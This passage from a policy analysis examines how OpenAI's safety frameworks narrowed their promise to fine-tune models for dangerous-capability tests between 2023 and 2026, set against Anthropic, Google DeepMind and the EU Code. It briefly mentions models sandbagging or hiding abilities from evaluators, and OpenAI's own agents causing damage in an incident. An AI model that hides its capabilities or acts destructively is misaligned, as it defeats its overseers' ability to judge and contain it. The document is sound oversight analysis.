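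OpenAI intended to run these evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. This was clearly far more demanding than a single test before release. A model with 100 times the effective compute of its predecessor has passed six full doublings, so fine-tuning one version for each of the four categories at each doubling would produce 24 models. At METR's target of $2 million per evaluation, testing them would cost $48 million. The real cost could have been much lower, since METR's figure was for a complete autonomy evaluation and OpenAI could have reused its training tasks.

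OpenAI also said that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scores by reproducing them or reviewing the methods. This could have shown outsiders whether the fine-tuning was done competently. However, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold audits, though the company's leaders or board could also ask for one.

### The narrower promise of 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the new version, evaluators try to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model OpenAI plans to deploy. They use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They should also tailor their effort to the access they expect attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

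OpenAI no longer promises task-specific fine-tuning for closed models, though its framework doesn't rule it out. The framework is less clear about closed models that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service. OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework. If evaluators are to have the same access as attackers, they should fine-tune these models too, but OpenAI's only example concerns published weights.

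Matching the attacker is reasonable because, as the comparison of closed and open-weight models showed, someone who can only send prompts will probably never get a model to do what a fine-tuned copy can. But someone who steals the model can fine-tune it. Suppose OpenAI would rate a model High if it finished 50 percent of a set of simulated attacks. A closed model finishes 30 percent without fine-tuning, and a thief could train it to finish 60 percent. Under the 2023 promise, evaluators would have had a good chance of finding that the model could reach 60 percent and strengthening security in time. Under the 2025 version, they may record 30 percent and conclude that the model does not need High-level security, which leaves it easier to steal. They would avoid this mistake only if their threat model included a thief who trains the model, or if they added a large enough safety margin.

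OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It promises to consider this uncertainty, watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. It lists sandbagging as a subject for further research, and suggests either finding a way to overcome it or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored honestly. It gives no figure for the general uncertainty and no method for calculating one.

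This missing figure matters more because of how OpenAI makes its decisions. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. These tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous capability, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the model scores lower, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further action is needed. It can also order a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or an expensive outside study, but it does not have to.

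In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate end-to-end operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A developer could therefore rate a closed model below High without fine-tuning it and, if the automated tests cover only component tasks, without having it attempt a whole attack. Either omission can make the score too low, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

OpenAI's list of changes describes the new passage as providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". The passage does add detail on settings, scaffolds and refusals, which the beta version covered only briefly or not at all. But the description omits that the passage also turns a promise about every tracked danger into an example about open weights. OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often than before and wanted tests that could keep pace, with periodic deep dives to check them,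 which may help explain the change.

### The documents of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It is OpenAI's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of the one OpenAI needs under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It does not mention fine-tuning as a way to elicit capabilities, and it mentions further training only as a reason to update a model's report, if the training materially changes what the model can do. It repeats that a one-time elicitation is a lower bound and adds that OpenAI will apply "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

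The new document doesn't cancel the 2025 wording. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach and said that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. But regulators who read only the document written for them would not learn that OpenAI expects to fine-tune open-weight models before testing them.

The safety margins are an improvement, although OpenAI doesn't say how large they are. Its example is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In the theft example, a margin of 25 points would raise the closed model's 30 percent to 55, and OpenAI would protect it as a High model. A margin of 10 would raise it only to 40, and the thief's 60 percent would still be a surprise. A margin is sure to be enough only if it is at least as large as the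 gain from training, which is hard to estimate if nobody has done the training.

OpenAI applied this rule to Astra, then an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the level above High, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Once a developer has decided to treat a model as Critical, it doesn't need a higher score from a fine-tuned version to justify safeguards at that level. This approach works well for models near a threshold but offers less protection when a model scores so low that the developer feels able to rule the danger out.

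Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The revised framework does not seem to have appeared. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and then to public release.

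The announcements since August are mainly about monitoring models, containing them and gathering evidence that they behave as intended. This is understandable after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents did the damage without an outside attacker training them. Task-specific fine-tuning is also less useful for assessing that kind of danger, because the fine-tuned copy can gain skills that the original model lacks. But it remains one of the few ways to check whether a model is hiding an ability, so it would still be useful in a framework that covers misaligned models.

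### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Other developers have promised less than OpenAI did in 2023, but some of their commitments are more specific about basic fine-tuning. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, set a minimum of fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals. Anthropic also promised to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from further fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting. An evaluator could meet that second commitment by estimating the gain, without training the model on a dangerous task. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so it may no longer make these commitments.

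As discussed earlier, Google DeepMind bases its elicitation effort on what a motivated bad actor could do. This gives it a reason to fine-tune a model when such an actor could do the same, but it isn't a promise to train every model on dangerous tasks.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Code lists fine-tuning as a possible technique. This makes it harder to justify ignoring fine-tuning where attackers could do it, but a signatory could still argue that attackers will only be able to prompt its model. Outside evaluators may not be able to check that argument by fine-tuning the model themselves because, according to Charnock and colleagues, the minimum access the Code requires for them does not include fine-tuning.

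The table compares the kinds of preparation that OpenAI and Anthropic have written into their frameworks. "Not stated" means only that the document doesn't commit the developer to that kind of preparation.

| Framework | Refusals removed | General agent preparation | Task-specific fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta version, 2023 | Yes, tests without safeguards | Tailored prompts; agent training not stated | Promised for all four categories |
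| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | Yes, almost no refusals | Best available scaffolds; agent training not stated | Given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2, 2024 | Yes, as few refusals as possible | Basic training in instruction following and tool use | To be considered where a realistic attacker could do it |

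All of these documents except the beta version let the developer judge how much effort an attacker would make. A developer can therefore keep its promise without ever training a closed model on a dangerous task. Outsiders may not notice if the developer breaks the promise, because the judgement depends on a threat model that it may not have published in full.

### The charge that OpenAI ignored its promise

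Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed companies' public reports in early 2025, while the beta framework was still in force. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he called OpenAI's commitment to test task-specific versions "truly laudable" and said no other company had made one. But he could not tell from the reports whether OpenAI was keeping the commitment. He thought all leading developers should do these tests, and that those unwilling or unable to could still make smaller improvements.

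When OpenAI published the 2025 version, Adler objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote him as saying the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still glad overall to see the framework updated. Their article includes no reply from OpenAI on this point.

Adler's review was about copies that evaluators fine-tune to see how dangerous a model could become. The 2025 framework also has a footnote about a different kind of fine-tuned model, the kind OpenAI makes from an earlier model it had judged to be below High. These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think they are significantly more capable. That rule concerns products, and a developer could reasonably adopt it while still training dangerous copies for its tests. Adler's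 objection is correct for closed models, but it is overstated if it includes open-weight ones, since OpenAI kept fine-tuning as its example for them.

Zack Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, made a stronger accusation in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He quotes the 2023 promise and writes that OpenAI "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part", and he says the same of the promise of independent audits. The footnote gives no evidence for the charge, and his post includes no response from OpenAI.

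Adler's more cautious conclusion is better supported. Public reports can show that OpenAI did not demonstrate compliance, but not that nobody at the company ever fine-tuned a model for a dangerous task. OpenAI could have answered both men by naming one closed model it had tested this way and describing the training in general terms. It apparently did not, which makes the accusation more plausible but does not prove it.

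Stein-Perlman also criticised the new framework for calling its results a lower bound, when the tests are meant to find an upper bound. He wanted OpenAI to add a buffer based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. The margins OpenAI announced in May 2026 partly meet this request. He thought a buffer could also be better than fitting all the testing in before a release, since OpenAI had rushed its evaluations to avoid a delay. A month of fine-tuning would be under the same pressure, and a training run might fail only because the team ran out of time.

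He overstates when he writes that the 2025 version contains nothing on the details of elicitation. It calls for specific model settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. But it doesn't specify how much effort is enough, for example with a token budget or a rule for when to stop improving a scaffold.

### What evaluators expected in 2022

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was on a team that helped start dangerous capability testing in 2022, commented on Adler's review. He remembered warning colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He wrote that his colleagues had agreed and expected to reach that point after starting with weaker techniques. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad to find that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

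This is one participant's memory of informal conversations, but other evidence supports it. ARC Evals cited the lack of fine-tuning as an important reason its GPT-4 tests were not yet robust, and OpenAI wrote fine-tuning into its framework by the end of that year. Early testers evidently saw prompting alone as temporary.

"Worse than useless" is too harsh a description of today's tests. A test without fine-tuning can show that a model is dangerous. In AISI's test, for example, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network without task-specific training. Such a test does more harm than good when a developer treats a low score as proof of safety and removes protections it would otherwise have kept. Kokotajlo's warning therefore applies best to a developer that tests an unmodified model, finds little dangerous capability and then publishes the weights.

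### What developers report doing

gpt-oss is the clearest case of a developer keeping its promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave fine-tuning as its example of testing for models with published weights. Four months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which clearly called for such testing, after fine-tuning tests that METR reviewed. The study doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its broader 2023 promise for the closed models it released while that promise was in force.

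Like OpenAI, Anthropic has fine-tuned a model for its safety tests. It did so with Claude 3 in 2024, as Greenblatt and colleagues noted. Developers therefore sometimes do more than prompt a finished model, even if they have never promised to fine-tune it for each danger.

Documented cases like these are rare, and most open-weight developers surveyed by Casper and colleagues reported no such tests. Developers may also have done work they did not report, because they considered the training method dangerous to publish or regarded it as a trade secret. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to redact or summarise its results for either reason. Developers might also report "post-training" without specifying whether it removed refusals, improved tool use or taught the model to attack networks. A low score means something very different after each of these, so readers cannot interpret it without knowing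 which kind of training the model received.

A developer's silence is still some evidence. A developer that has trained a model hard on dangerous tasks and still found it harmless has a much stronger safety argument than one that has only tried prompting, and it can make that argument without publishing the recipe, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If a developer repeatedly leaves out such results, the more likely explanation is that it did not do the work, although this inference is weak for any single model.

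Government institutes and independent evaluators can't easily do the fine-tuning that developers omit. They need the developer's permission to train a closed model, and even with permission, they often get too little time. An institute's report may therefore describe a test without task-specific fine-tuning even if the evaluators thought it was necessary.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator with that access could probably find out whether OpenAI had trained a copy of a model for a dangerous task and how seriously it had tried.

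In the first assignments, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for models that might covertly work against their developers, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. These are sensible priorities after the summer's incidents, but none of the assignments is to find out how dangerous an attacker could make a model by training it.

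### Whether ordinary training has replaced the separate step

In 2022, when evaluators planned to add fine-tuning later, released models were mostly chat assistants with little training in using tools. Developers now train their products to write code, use a command line and work for hours without help. The models customers use may therefore already have much of the capability that task-specific fine-tuning would once have brought out. If so, developers could drop the separate step without losing much information, and their narrower promises would reflect a change in the models more than a loss of commitment.

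The gpt-oss result supports this view for hacking, where extra training barely helped. OpenAI's account of Astra also fits, since the company saw significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity together. When ordinary training makes a model better at finding and fixing software faults, the model probably also gets better at exploiting them. So a developer might learn more by testing the newest model promptly than by spending a month fine-tuning an older one.

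But OpenAI does not say it narrowed the promise because ordinary training had made this fine-tuning unnecessary. The 2025 framework bases the decision to fine-tune on what access attackers will have, not on how well OpenAI has already trained the model. If ordinary training were enough, OpenAI could have dropped the step for open-weight models too. Instead, it kept the step for those models and carried it out on gpt-oss, which already had extensive training as an agent.

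The argument also applies better to some dangers than others, because product training covers software far more thoroughly than laboratory work. OpenAI had to create special practice material to train gpt-oss to find mistakes in biological protocols, and the model still did worse than the experts. A developer therefore can't conclude from a small gain in hacking that training would add little in biology. Even in hacking, Li and colleagues report a large gain for recent Qwen models, which is a reason to measure the effect again for each new generation.

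Practical obstacles may now discourage the tests as well. As of August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for any work involving Astra or cyber models, and many Astra workloads were still paused until they met the new standard. It estimated that monitored inference takes roughly 20 percent more computing. By November, it had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. Its biology training for gpt-oss relied on a web browser, so repeating that training on a frontier model would probably require a stored copy of the relevant pages.

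A developer facing these obstacles could reasonably assume that its strongest closed model is dangerous and protect it accordingly. Ordinary agent training is a good reason to expect a smaller gain from fine-tuning, but a developer that wants to declare a model safe would still have to show that the gain is small for the particular danger it is ruling out.
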